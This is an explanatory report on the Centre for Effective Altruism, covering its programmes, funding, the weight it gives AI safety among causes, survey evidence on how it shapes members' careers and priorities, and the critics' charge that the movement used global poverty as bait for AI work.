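# The Centre for Effective Altruism and careers in AI safety

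## What the Centre for Effective Altruism does and how its programmes lead to AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It took shape about fifteen years ago, and its followers act on it mainly through their donations and their choice of career. They use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that a person might work on, such as global health or animal welfare. AI safety is another cause area, and consists of technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

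The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the effective altruism (EA) movement without directing it. It runs conferences, funds and advises local groups, and hosts the movement's main online forum. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that it would be false to say EA is AI safety. He added that global health has for years received much more money than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). CEA's programmes mostly affect how much attention causes get, rather than how much money, and that attention may influence the careers people choose.

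### History, size and money

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord set up CEA in the early 2010s as a legal home for two projects. One was Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity. The other was 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the number of hours in a working life. More projects joined over the years, including the team that ran conferences and groups, which was also called CEA. The board eventually renamed the umbrella body Effective Ventures to end the confusion, according to the notice *CEA Ops is now EV Ops*.

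Effective Ventures is breaking up. Its British trustees decided in November 2023 to turn every project into an independent organisation, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The Centre for the Governance of AI left in November 2024, and 80,000 Hours left on 31 March 2025. 80,000 Hours is therefore legally separate from CEA, but the two remain close. CEA's chief operating officer, Anna Weldon, joined one of 80,000 Hours' new boards, according to 80000_Hours's *80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards*.

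It is unclear whether CEA itself has finished leaving Effective Ventures. It announced the plan in January 2024, in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*. Two years later it was the last project still inside, and its chief executive and his chief of staff were aiming to leave in early to mid-2026 (Zach and Oscar, 2026). A new American charity, Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., already collects donations through a page for *Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) Events*, but an undated footer on CEA's website still describes CEA as an Effective Ventures project.

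CEA had 66 core staff at the end of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, and its operating costs that year were $21.8 million. Some of the staff growth came from reorganisation, as 13 of the year's 38 new hires transferred from Effective Ventures' operations team or from EA Funds, a grantmaker that CEA absorbed in July 2025. Spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, but Zach and Oscar reported that participation grew by 20–25% at every level of engagement that CEA tracks, against targets of 7.5–10%. Participation had fallen in the previous two years, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA.

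Most of CEA's money comes from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its grants database entries for the *Centre for Effective Altruism* include $23.2 million of general support from May 2024, filed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The team of that name concentrates on risks from emerging technologies and does not fund global health.

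### From general principles to AI

CEA calls its approach "principles-first", meaning that it promotes ways of deciding how to help above any single cause area. *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024) lists four principles. Scope sensitivity means that saving a thousand lives matters far more than saving ten. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, whether or not they are nearby or similar to the helper. A "scout mindset" is the habit of looking for the truth instead of defending one's own ideas. The fourth principle is recognising tradeoffs, since time and money are limited.

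None of these mentions AI, and the connection is indirect. Robinson applies impartiality to people in low-income countries, to animals and to future generations. Someone who counts future people and thinks numbers matter will worry a great deal about anything that could cut human history short. EA writers call a risk of human extinction, or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, an "existential risk", and they count advanced AI and engineered pandemics among these risks. They use "longtermism" for the view that effects on the far future are a key consideration in deciding how to do good. Robinson notes that people can work on these risks without being longtermists, because some think the threat to people alive today is reason enough.

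CEA's online introductory programme introduces newcomers to this reasoning. As Robinson described the syllabus in August 2024, the first three weeks use examples from global health to show how widely charities differ in impact, and readings on animal welfare to encourage concern for a wider range of beings. The next three weeks cover the "most important century" thesis, longtermism and risks from AI. The final weeks ask participants to think for themselves, introduce less common causes and cover how to put the ideas into practice.

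AI enters that sequence earlier than the week labels suggest. The "most important century" thesis comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at the AI company Anthropic, and it rests largely on the prospect that AI will enormously speed up science and technology this century. So the middle block is close to a single argument about AI and the long-run future, and it takes up as much of the course as global health and animals combined. The topics also follow the order of the argument, since a reader who has not accepted impartiality and scope sensitivity has little reason to accept longtermism. Critics complain that this order misleads newcomers.

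### Groups

Many participants join a local group after the course, or came to the course through one. CEA supports hundreds of these groups. In the year to June 2025 it worked with more than 100 university groups through a mentorship scheme, the Organizer Support Program, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). In calendar year 2025 the scheme reached 223 organisers from 50 countries, according to CEA's job advertisement *Program Manager, Global Groups* (2026). CEA also gives extra attention to a few "pilot" universities, and in 2025 it revived the group at Stanford.

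City and national groups can pay staff with Community Building Grants. In April 2024 the grants totalled more than $2.5 million a year and funded over 20 full-time posts in 14 places, including London, New York, Washington and India. The grants continue, but EA Funds is due to take over evaluating applicants, as CEA explained in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (2026).

CEA sets no quota of causes, so how much a member hears about AI depends on who runs the group. Naomi N (2024), in *CEA is hiring a Community Building Grants Associate (apply by 28 April)*, an advertisement of 10 April 2024, listed some results of the funded groups. One group had introduced somebody to AI safety who went on to join the technical safety staff at Anthropic. Other members had entered policy jobs in AI and biosecurity, and reported that they would not have thought of those jobs without their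 group. The list also included members who had prepared to start global health charities such as Lafiya Nigeria, which works on access to contraception.

These are success stories chosen by a recruiter. The case shows that the route exists, but not how common it is, because there is no count of the members who heard the same introduction and did something else. The advertisement also does not name the person at Anthropic or the group.

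### Conferences

EA Global is CEA's main conference series. CEA holds three a year, in San Francisco, London and New York, with over 3,000 attendees in total, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Associate and Senior Associate roles with the Events Team* (2026). The 2025 London conference was the largest up to then, with 1,596 people. Local communities organise smaller conferences, called EAGx, with CEA's support. The newer EA Summits are for newcomers and people at an early stage, and CEA expanded them from three events to nine in 2025. Applicants to EA Global must show that they understand EA principles and act on them, but they don't have to work on any particular cause.

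For 2023 there are figures on what attendees could hear. Robinson reported that 33% of the content on the three main stages dealt with cross-cause matters, such as how to compare causes or build skills. He split the rest by cause. Multiplying his percentages by the remaining 67% gives each cause's share of everything on the main stages:

| Main-stage content at EA Global, 2023 | Share of cause-specific content | Share of all content |
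|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause | – | 33% |
| Existential risk | 64% | about 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | about 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | about 10% |

AI made up at most 43% of the cause-specific sessions, because that figure covers all existential risks, including pandemics and nuclear war. Robinson gave no finer breakdown, but AI would have matched all of global health if it made up just a third of the existential-risk content. The table also leaves out workshops and meetups, where more of the programme was cross-cause.

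The 2023 shares are old, but CEA does not appear to have moved away from AI since then. In 2024 it devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities. It dropped that theme for the 2025 event, but in the year to June 2025 it set up a team dedicated to special events on AI for people already experienced in EA.

Talks are in any case only part of what people come for. Attendees look each other up in an app and book one-to-one meetings, so that a student who has just finished the introductory course can sit down with someone who does AI safety research for a living and ask how they got the job. Such a meeting can produce a reading list, an introduction to an employer or a change of mind. (In a survey by Coefficient Giving of people who work on global catastrophic risks, a third said that the conferences had helped them significantly in working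 out their careers.)

Robinson's own history suggests why conversation might change minds that a syllabus can't. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety and got nowhere. Robinson then took a research job at Open Philanthropy, drawn by its commitment to doing as much good as possible, and managed grants in global health and farm animal welfare. He regarded AI safety as a delusion of privileged technology workers. He writes that he changed his mind through many hours of talk with people who disagreed with him about causes but shared his values, and who were often vegans giving a tenth of their income to the global poor. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference in October 2026, similarly told AFP that the rise of AI as a cause had at first put him off, but that he now thinks he was "totally wrong about it", as eNCA reported. Both men stayed in the movement,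 and reporters at an EA conference are less likely to meet people who were put off and left.

### Jobs and fellowships

Some people find a position through a contact they made at a conference or in a group. CEA has also begun to direct people to vacancies itself. In 2025 it launched a four-day online bootcamp for people who want to change careers, and it took over the EA Opportunities Board, a website that lists jobs, internships, fellowships and courses.

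The board covers many causes, and visitors to its front page, *Impactful opportunities*, can filter by twelve of them, from climate change to mental health. On *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a safety post at the London company Faculty appeared with eight similar listings, nearly all of them in AI or its overlap with biosecurity. They included a research post at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and an investigator's job at Anthropic. Because these listings were selected for their similarity to an AI job, they don't show AI's share of the board as a whole.

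It is also unclear how many people the board places. In another recruitment notice, *Product Lead, Opportunities Board*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) treated it as an open question whether the board can attract enough visitors and whether enough of them will end up in high-impact roles. CEA is optimistic mainly because of the record of similar boards, especially the one at 80,000 Hours.

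### What sets the weight of each cause

Although CEA is a principles-first organisation, it still has to choose conference speakers and readings. Robinson acknowledged that when CEA has had to choose between causes, it has given AI safety more attention than the others. He expected this to continue, though he sometimes worries that it can go too far. He attributed the emphasis to the opinions of staff, the wishes of funders and the views of experienced insiders.

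Staff opinions matter because CEA's employees constantly make small judgement calls. In an informal 2023 survey, they named about five key priorities each on average. Mitigating existential risk came up most often, followed by existential security from AI.

Funders influence what CEA does. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend money from a team devoted to catastrophic risks on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA must also show progress on the measures its funders care about if it wants the next grant. Robinson said he would like to run more events on animals and global health, but that funders in those areas differ in what they will pay for community building. He also hoped to diversify CEA's income, but the merger with EA Funds has done little for that so far. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, but that money is to give away, not to cover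 CEA's running costs.

The insiders are people in key roles at EA organisations, along with experts on particular causes or on comparing causes. CEA has little in-house expertise in comparing causes, so some deference to insiders can look like humility. Robinson was still ambivalent about it because he worried about creating an echo chamber. CEA might look at a survey of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leading figures in the movement, and conclude that existential risk deserves more emphasis. It would then invite more people who work on existential risk to the next forum, and the next survey would show even more support for that cause.

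Robinson did not think he had to settle how far to defer, because staff, funders and insiders all favour existential risk. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three groups are not independent. The funder pays for the programmes, and the programmes help to produce the people who later become staff and insiders. He conceded in a footnote that highly engaged members "have been selected to agree with current EA ideas".

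Robinson rejected the alternative of copying the wider community's priorities, as measured by surveys. This would give equal weight to everyone's views, though some people have thought about the question much more than others and their views may well change. It would also assume that CEA exists to serve the community, whereas he sees the community as CEA's "team, not its customers" in an effort to improve the world.

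That last phrase drew the most resistance in the replies to his post. A commenter called AGB pointed out that four of CEA's five programmes work by providing services to community members, which makes those members customers, as parishioners are customers of a church. Oliver Habryka, who helped to found EA Global, argued that CEA holds much of its power because the community lent it, on the condition that CEA acts on the community's behalf. Another commenter, Jason, thought the obligation varied by programme. He reasoned that anyone who dislikes the balance of causes at a conference can organise a different one, but a university usually has room for only one EA group. On his view, CEA is fairly free to decide how much of EA Global to devote to AI, but much less free to decide this for the university groups, where many students first hear of EA.

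## What surveys show about its influence on careers and priorities

How CEA divides its attention between causes matters mainly if its programmes change what people do later. The best evidence on careers comes from two surveys by CEA's main funder. The main source on which causes people favour is the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire from the research group Rethink Priorities that is open to anyone in the community.

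### Who credits CEA for their career

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. According to *Introduction & Takeaways* by Rose, the employee who ran the project, the invitations went mostly to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. No question had more than 217 answers.

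Respondents first answered an open question by listing anything since their teenage years that had raised the good they expected to do above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. They then picked the four most important items. Later they rated how far each of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them, and could give the highest rating to at most three. Open Philanthropy converted these ratings into "impact points", giving 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with the same numbers below zero for hindrances.

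Open Philanthropy scored each influence by dividing its net points by the net points of all influences combined. On its point scale, one person whom a conference helped a lot counted as much as ten whom it helped slightly, and Open Philanthropy accepted that others might prefer a different scale. It also produced a weighted version of the scores, multiplying each respondent's points by a rough guess at the altruistic value of that person's career.

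No single influence received more than 10% of the points. CEA was one of seven that did well on every measure the funder used. The others were 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Most of CEA's points came from EA Global and EAGx. On the open-ended question, fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents put CEA among their top factors, but the answers varied so widely that CEA still ranked third before weighting.

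The rankings depended a lot on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. EA groups ranked first or tied for first when respondents named influences unprompted, but fourth or seventh when they were given a list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second with the list and 13th or 15th without it. It suggested that readers mostly ignore its own ranking, because it could see who gave each answer and because it funded other items on the list. Some of that caution should also apply to CEA's ranking, since respondents knew they were answering the organisation that paid for CEA's conferences.

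University groups earned far more points than city or national ones. Open Philanthropy found that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard took 44% of all points for groups of any kind, or 53% after weighting. Those four groups were older than most, and some groups at other leading universities started only in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that running the group had deepened their involvement. Rose thought most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, so it barely covers programmes that CEA built later.

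The funder ran a similar survey in 2023, and Asya Bergal of its capacity-building team has since published the counts. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. They too named their four most important influences without a list to choose from.

| Influence named among the top four, 2023 | Respondents | Share of 329 |
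|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| CEA itself | 6 | 2% |

One person could name several of CEA's programmes, so the number who credited at least one can only be given as a range. If everyone who named the Forum or CEA also named a conference, 38 people (12%) credited at least one of the three. If nobody named more than one, 55 people (17%) did. Including university groups raises the range to between 82 people (25%) and 137 (42%), but not every university group was CEA's, and some respondents may have meant a separate AI safety group, like the one at Harvard. The 12–17% range is therefore the safer estimate of how many people put something CEA runs or directly supports among their top four influences. University groups add an unknown amount to that.

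The wider community also credits these programmes. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 25.6% of respondents chose EA groups as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good, behind personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the 2024 survey, 22.9% chose EA Global or EAGx as an influence over the previous twelve months, as did 35.7% of highly engaged members. Respondents chose from a list, which probably raised these figures. Groups seem to matter more after people have heard of EA than in introducing them to it. Only about 8% of the 2024 respondents had first heard of EA through a group, but 31% said a group had been important in getting them involved.

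### Recalled influence and real difference

The two career surveys have weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. In both, the funder chose respondents who had succeeded or looked likely to, and it was paying for many of the programmes they might credit. If a conference helped twenty students into AI safety and put thirty others off the subject, such a survey might include the twenty but would almost certainly miss the thirty. Rose acknowledged that his data included very little about people who turned away.

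People who sincerely report what influenced them may also be wrong about what they would have done otherwise. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the AI safety research programme MATS, was one of several people who told Bergal how they got into the field. He read the rationality forum LessWrong at school, but did not expect advanced AI soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. He helped to run the EA group at the University of Queensland during his physics doctorate. His interests moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then, after he read Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, to AI risk. He then took an online course, made two unsuccessful applications, took part in a pilot of MATS and attended a workshop in Berkeley. He might have entered AI safety without the group, but neither he nor a funder counting his answers can know for certain.

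CEA has tried to estimate this counterfactual influence for some of its groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its larger grants in 2019. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA ideas, and graded each case by how much difference it expected the group to have made:

| CEA's judgement | Members | Share of 145 |
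|---|---|---|
| Strong case of impact | 3 | 2% |
| Moderate case | 19 | 13% |
| Weak case | 64 | 44% |
| No significant action of this kind | 59 | 41% |

A group could change someone's career and still produce a case that CEA classed as "weak". CEA confirmed to a commenter that its approach was to multiply the expected value of a person's change by the share of that change it attributed to the group. Its example of a weak case was a person who had taken a job at an organisation close to EA and believed they would not have considered it without their group. Its example of a strong case was a technical researcher at a longtermist organisation who had gone to more than twenty group events in a year. A group retreat had led this person to technical workshops and career coaching, and they thought that contact with the community had made them more likely to work in their field.

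The funder had surveyed successful people and asked them to look back, whereas CEA surveyed group members and asked what they had gone on to do. CEA's method is better for finding out how often a group changes a career, and by CEA's grading, large effects were rare. A few large effects could still justify the grants if those people do very valuable work. However, CEA was evaluating its own programme, and fewer members replied than it had expected. Less interested members were probably the most likely to ignore the survey. CEA also did not break down the results by cause, so it is unknown how many of these cases involved AI.

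The same review includes feedback from 192 students on an online summit in 2020. Of these, 12 reported a major change of plan and 78 a minor one. One student had assumed that AI policy required a doctorate in machine learning, but began to consider the field seriously after hearing at the summit that a master's degree was probably ideal. CEA did not report how many of these plans the students carried out.

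### The rise of AI among members' priorities

Since 2015 the EA Survey has asked people to rate causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Global poverty had a clear lead at the start. It was still the highest-rated cause in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, but its average rating had fallen steadily while the averages for AI risk and animal welfare had risen.

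By 2024 AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty. About 1,850 people answered the questions on causes, and 35% called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize*, a summary for Rethink Priorities, that roughly 70% rated each of the two as a top or near-top priority. Animal welfare had kept rising too, and 21% called it a top priority. There appears to be no newer survey, and a reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been none in 2025.

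The change came earlier on another measure. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, the long-term future was already the most popular answer, with 41%, when people could choose only one broad area. Global poverty was still the largest single cause when respondents rated specific causes, because support for the long-term future was split among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other risks.

Rethink Priorities also asked in 2019 whether people had changed cause since becoming involved, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered had. Of those who had changed, 57% had originally favoured global poverty and 11% climate change, and a little over half now chose the long-term future when they had to pick one area. Multiplying the shares suggests that nearly a quarter of all respondents had changed cause and now favoured the long-term future.

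Of the people who favoured the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, whereas 84% of those who favoured global poverty had never changed. Among people who had started with poverty or animal welfare, AI was the most common top priority in 2019, though well under half chose it. These figures depend on people correctly remembering which causes they used to favour.

An earlier comparison does not rely on memory. Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who took the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. Over those two years, 36 people (19.6%) raised AI into their top or near-top priorities and 7 (3.8%) dropped it. By the same test, poverty gained 9 supporters and lost 17. The group is small and the data are old, but this is direct evidence that some people in the movement changed their minds in favour of AI.

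### Changed minds or a changed membership

More engaged members give AI and the long-term future more weight. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked people how they would divide the movement's resources. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks, and less engaged respondents gave 29.7%. Less engaged respondents gave 45.8% to causes that help people in the near term, compared with 29.6% from highly engaged respondents.

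Involvement in EA may well persuade some people to prioritise AI, which would explain part of the gap. But the same gap would appear if people who care most about global health tended to leave, or if the movement recruited people who were already worried about AI and they became its most engaged members. In either case, the group's average opinion could change a lot without anyone changing their mind.

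If 30 of a group's 100 members favour AI and half of the other 70 leave, AI's share rises from 30% to 46% (30 of 65), although nobody has changed their mind. The share would also reach 46% if 30 newcomers joined who all favoured AI (60 of 130), or if 16 existing members were persuaded and nobody joined or left. Readers of a survey that reported only the percentages before and after could not tell which of these had happened. Rethink Priorities warned in 2020 that its own trends could reflect people leaving and joining.

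Rethink Priorities once estimated retention in effective altruism at around 60% by checking how many respondents to later surveys gave an early joining date. Some of the missing people may have stopped filling in surveys without leaving. For *Retention in EA*, a CEA employee interviewed people whom colleagues and other interviewees had recommended as knowledgeable about the subject. Eleven said that members leave because they can't find a way to contribute, and nine mentioned cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict, which the tally groups together.

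The 2024 survey gives mixed evidence on whether members who favour global health are more likely to leave. People who gave AI a high priority tended to be more satisfied with the community, while those who gave global health the highest priority were less satisfied than those who gave it a middling one. But members' expectations of still being involved in three years hardly varied with their views on either cause. This is some evidence that members who favour global health have not left at a higher rate in recent years, although the survey did not include people who had already left.

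The evidence on recruitment is also mixed. In 2015, newcomers supported global poverty as a cause less than established members did, but by 2017 they supported it more, and they supported AI less. Hurford and Barnett thought it was unclear how much of this difference arose because established members had moved away from poverty and how much because they had always cared less about it. So, at least in 2017, the movement was not simply gaining members who were already worried about AI when they joined.

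Part of the gap may also come from the definition of engagement. The questionnaire's examples of the highest level include leading an EA group full-time and working at an EA-aligned organisation. A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities may be just as committed as a group organiser, but she could easily rate herself lower. One reader of an earlier survey complained that this makes supporters of global health look less engaged than they are.

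The comparison of 2015 with 2017 and the 2019 answers about past causes strongly suggest that some people were persuaded, but how much CEA contributed is much less clear. In the 2019 data, members of LessWrong or the EA Forum, which CEA hosts, were about 17 percentage points less likely to choose global poverty, after allowing for other differences between respondents. People who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to choose the long-term future. Rethink Priorities warned against reading much into these associations because its model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices. People already interested in AI also have more reason to join LessWrong or ask for that coaching.

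## The charge of bait and switch

Many people who joined effective altruism to fight global poverty later came to favour work on AI, and some critics say that the movement's leaders planned this. According to these critics, the leaders cared most about existential risk but knew the subject would put people off, so they advertised evidence-based charity for the poor, won trust and recruits, and then moved the keenest recruits on to AI. A student who joined to buy malaria nets might be studying machine learning three years later, without having been told at the start that the organisers hoped for this.

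The charge combines three claims: that leaders held these priorities early, that they hid them, and that they led newcomers to a choice the newcomers would otherwise have refused. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### Public-facing and core EA

The most detailed case comes from a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argued that the movement has always produced two kinds of material. "Public-facing" EA, in popular books, talks and newspaper columns, was about giving to the global poor. "Core" EA, on the movement's own forums, was about existential risk and above all AI. In her view the same phrases served for both:

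| Phrase | Public-facing meaning | Core meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter wherever they live | People matter whenever they live |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials of aid programmes | Estimates that multiply a huge benefit by a small, subjective probability |
| Doing good | Supporting charities that help the poor | Helping future people, partly by funding EA members who work on their behalf |

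She watched the movement online for four years without taking part, and collected more than 12,000 texts, including forum posts, syllabuses, tax forms and deleted web pages. Her analysis uses 4,836 of them. She did no interviews, because she expected members to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

This is a good way to find out what influential people wrote when they thought they were among friends. It is less useful for judging how common their views were, because she prioritized posts by leaders and posts about recruitment and did not report how many of the texts supported her reading. It also provides little information about newcomers who never posted.

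Gleiberman calls the shared vocabulary a "credibility bridge" that recruits cross in small steps from an uncontroversial position to a radical one. She connects it to a "funnel model" that CEA published in 2018. CEA sorted people into levels from "audience" to "leadership" and tried to move some of them all the way through. CEA's levels measured commitment, but Hurford and Barnett's report on the 2017 EA Survey also placed causes in the funnel, with poverty at the top and AI towards the bottom. Gleiberman writes that she has no doubt members sincerely believe they are doing good.

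A reader on the EA Forum replied that the ambiguity need not have been deliberate. "Do the most good" leads to malaria nets if you think nobody can influence the long-term future, and to AI safety if you think people can. That explains how the phrase can have two meanings, but not why some people advised each other to mention only one of them.

In a second paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), Gleiberman called EA "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", the project of transforming human beings through technology. She argued that EA's leaders and funders talk about the dangers of AI and biotechnology while promoting the development of both. This accusation goes beyond recruitment to the purpose of safety work.

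Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, retold the charge for a wider audience in a Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. She relied heavily on Gleiberman but added more forum posts and a section on AI lobbying. She also made a stronger accusation, that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members.

Weiss-Blatt's evidence doesn't establish a bait and switch. It includes a LessWrong post from November 2012 in which MacAskill wrote that existential risk dwarfs poverty relief if you take the arguments about that risk seriously. She quotes this condition at first, but her conclusion omits it and presents the remark as a flat statement of his priorities. In the same post, MacAskill also called saving a life in the developing world a good thing.

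### What the founders believed

There is good evidence that some founders cared about existential risk before EA had a name. Ord thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced him to the subject on the day they met in 2003. According to Gleiberman, Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he came up with Giving What We Can in 2007. Nick Beckstead, who helped found Giving What We Can's first American chapter and later CEA, was working on a doctorate about the far future by 2011, while telling the media about ending global poverty. Crary (2026) drew a more moderate conclusion from the same history in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, writing that EA "wasn't AI-oriented" but grew out of discussions about advanced AI.

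MacAskill has said that he took a long time to come round to longtermism and that the idea initially left him cold. Gleiberman considers this misleading. MacAskill's posts from 2010 to 2012 treat existential risk as a serious option, but they don't show when he began to rank it above poverty. Ordinary members seem to have been less interested. In 2011 an anonymous leader of Giving What We Can described its "hardcore" members as heavily interested in existential risk, but said that only 10–15% of the general membership was.

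### What they told the public

The same anonymous leader, who posted as "utilitymonster", also provided the most damaging evidence of concealment. A high-school student had noticed that the project that became 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved" and never mentioned other causes to donate to. The leader replied that this was exactly right, and that the project should use lives saved as its "public face", let committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources to reducing that risk if an excellent opportunity came up.

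Others were just as frank. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the same year that only "sending money to Africa" could be the public face of EA. Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that his fundraising group prioritized long-term causes, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

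None of these three ran CEA, and some insiders objected to the practice. Ozy Brennan, another blogger, complained in 2017 that people who gave only to an AI safety institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples. Brennan thought everyone should name the cause they believed was best.

Little of this was secret, either. Anyone who read the public forums would soon have found the interest in AI, though someone who saw only the talks and newspaper columns could easily have missed it. Peter Singer's popular 2015 book about EA ended with a chapter on existential risk, although he presented it as the outer edge of a philosophical conversation. Gleiberman herself says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". The evidence therefore supports a charge of selective emphasis, mainly between about 2011 and 2016, that was deliberate in a few cases.

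In 2021, Oliver Habryka wrote that EA would break "implicit promises" to the outside world if it stopped supporting other causes. Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt both say he wanted to keep that support only for EA's public image, but his concern was about honesty. He was also admitting that the movement had led outsiders to expect it to support those causes.

Organisers have since become more careful. In 2019 EA Hub, a website for local groups, warned them that newcomers might feel a "bait and switch" and advised them to mention a wide range of causes. CEA's introductory course also lists AI in its syllabus.

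### The 2018 Handbook and CEA's admissions

By 2018 CEA was facing almost the opposite complaint, that it was pushing AI too openly. It had published a second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, a collection of essays and talks for newcomers. One reader calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes, and added that the articles on poverty and animals spent more than half their length on reasons not to choose those causes. *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (2018) quoted this complaint and treated the Handbook as part of a wider trend. At that year's EA Global conferences, talks on far-future causes took up 13.5 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for near-term causes.

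The reader also pointed out that only 16% of people in the EA Survey had put AI first. Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, replied by counting the staff at 17 EA organisations. About two-thirds worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% on poverty and 12% on animals. Another reader objected that this left out people who fight poverty from a government department or a large aid charity, even those who had taken these jobs because of EA ideas. Lewis himself doubted that the Handbook's contents should be based on his count.

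Their underlying disagreement was about who counts as part of the movement. Gleiberman's thesis depends on the same question, since she classes most people who give priority to poverty as "grassroots" supporters on the movement's edge. If those supporters count as full members, the movement's concern with poverty was never just a front.

Max Dalton, who edited the Handbook and later led CEA, apologised. He explained that AI had received several articles because readers were more likely to misunderstand it than global health. CEA now lists the Handbook among its errors in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we’ve made*, a page last updated in January 2024, along with four other failures to represent causes fairly:

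| Project | Period | What CEA says it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global | 2015–2016 | Offered no strong content on animal advocacy |
| EA Leaders Forum | 2016–2019 | Kept the name while inviting mostly people concerned with catastrophic risks or the long term |
| Reading list on EffectiveAltruism.org | Late 2017 to early 2021 | Covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty |
| *Effective Altruism Handbook*, second edition | 2018 | Presented the views of some staff as those of EA as a whole |
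| In-Depth EA Program | Early 2021 to 2022 | Gave less attention to global health and animals than to AI and biological risks |

These admissions count against the charge of bait and switch. For more than three years, the reading list on the movement's main website covered longtermist causes and had nothing on global poverty, then the community's most popular cause. Anyone using poverty as bait would have put it on the list. The admissions support a different complaint, that CEA passed off its own staff's priorities as the community's. A newcomer could see the AI material and still overestimate how many people in EA agreed with it.

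### Whether newcomers would have refused

The hardest claim to test is that newcomers ended up with a priority they would have rejected if organisers had been open from the start. Some people did feel misled. Sam Hilton, a former community builder, wrote in 2020 that he had come across concerns about organisers who offered to help people work out how to do good after the organisers had already decided on the answer. Techdirt reported that he felt his own career coach at 80,000 Hours had a "hidden agenda" to push him towards AI.

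An open syllabus doesn't fully answer Hilton. An organiser can list AI in the course outline and still mislead people by presenting the choice of cause as an open question while privately counting only one answer as a success.

Other members describe the same path without resentment. One came to EA for GiveWell's recommended charities, took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, thought the case for focusing on the far future was sound, but he was uneasy about the gap between the public material and the views of the movement's core. With some exaggeration, he compared it to "a conspiracy or a church".

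People can also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who stops giving to a local animal shelter because malaria nets do more good has already accepted that she should change her plans when she finds a better option. She might later move from nets to AI for the same reason, and that would not be underhand if she could see the argument and was free to reject it. Following the crowd is more worrying. Austin Chen, a technology entrepreneur, wrote in 2020 that the smart people he trusted in EA all seemed to be longtermists, and that he felt "a vague obligation to join in too".

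Robinson's change of mind fits either reading. Nobody hid AI safety from him, but conversations with people in EA persuaded him after his friend's direct appeals had failed. He takes this as a reason to keep a community that spans several causes. A critic could reply that those people's generosity made him trust a conclusion that the arguments alone had not convinced him of. Both could be true, since it is reasonable to listen more carefully to people who have shown that they care about others.

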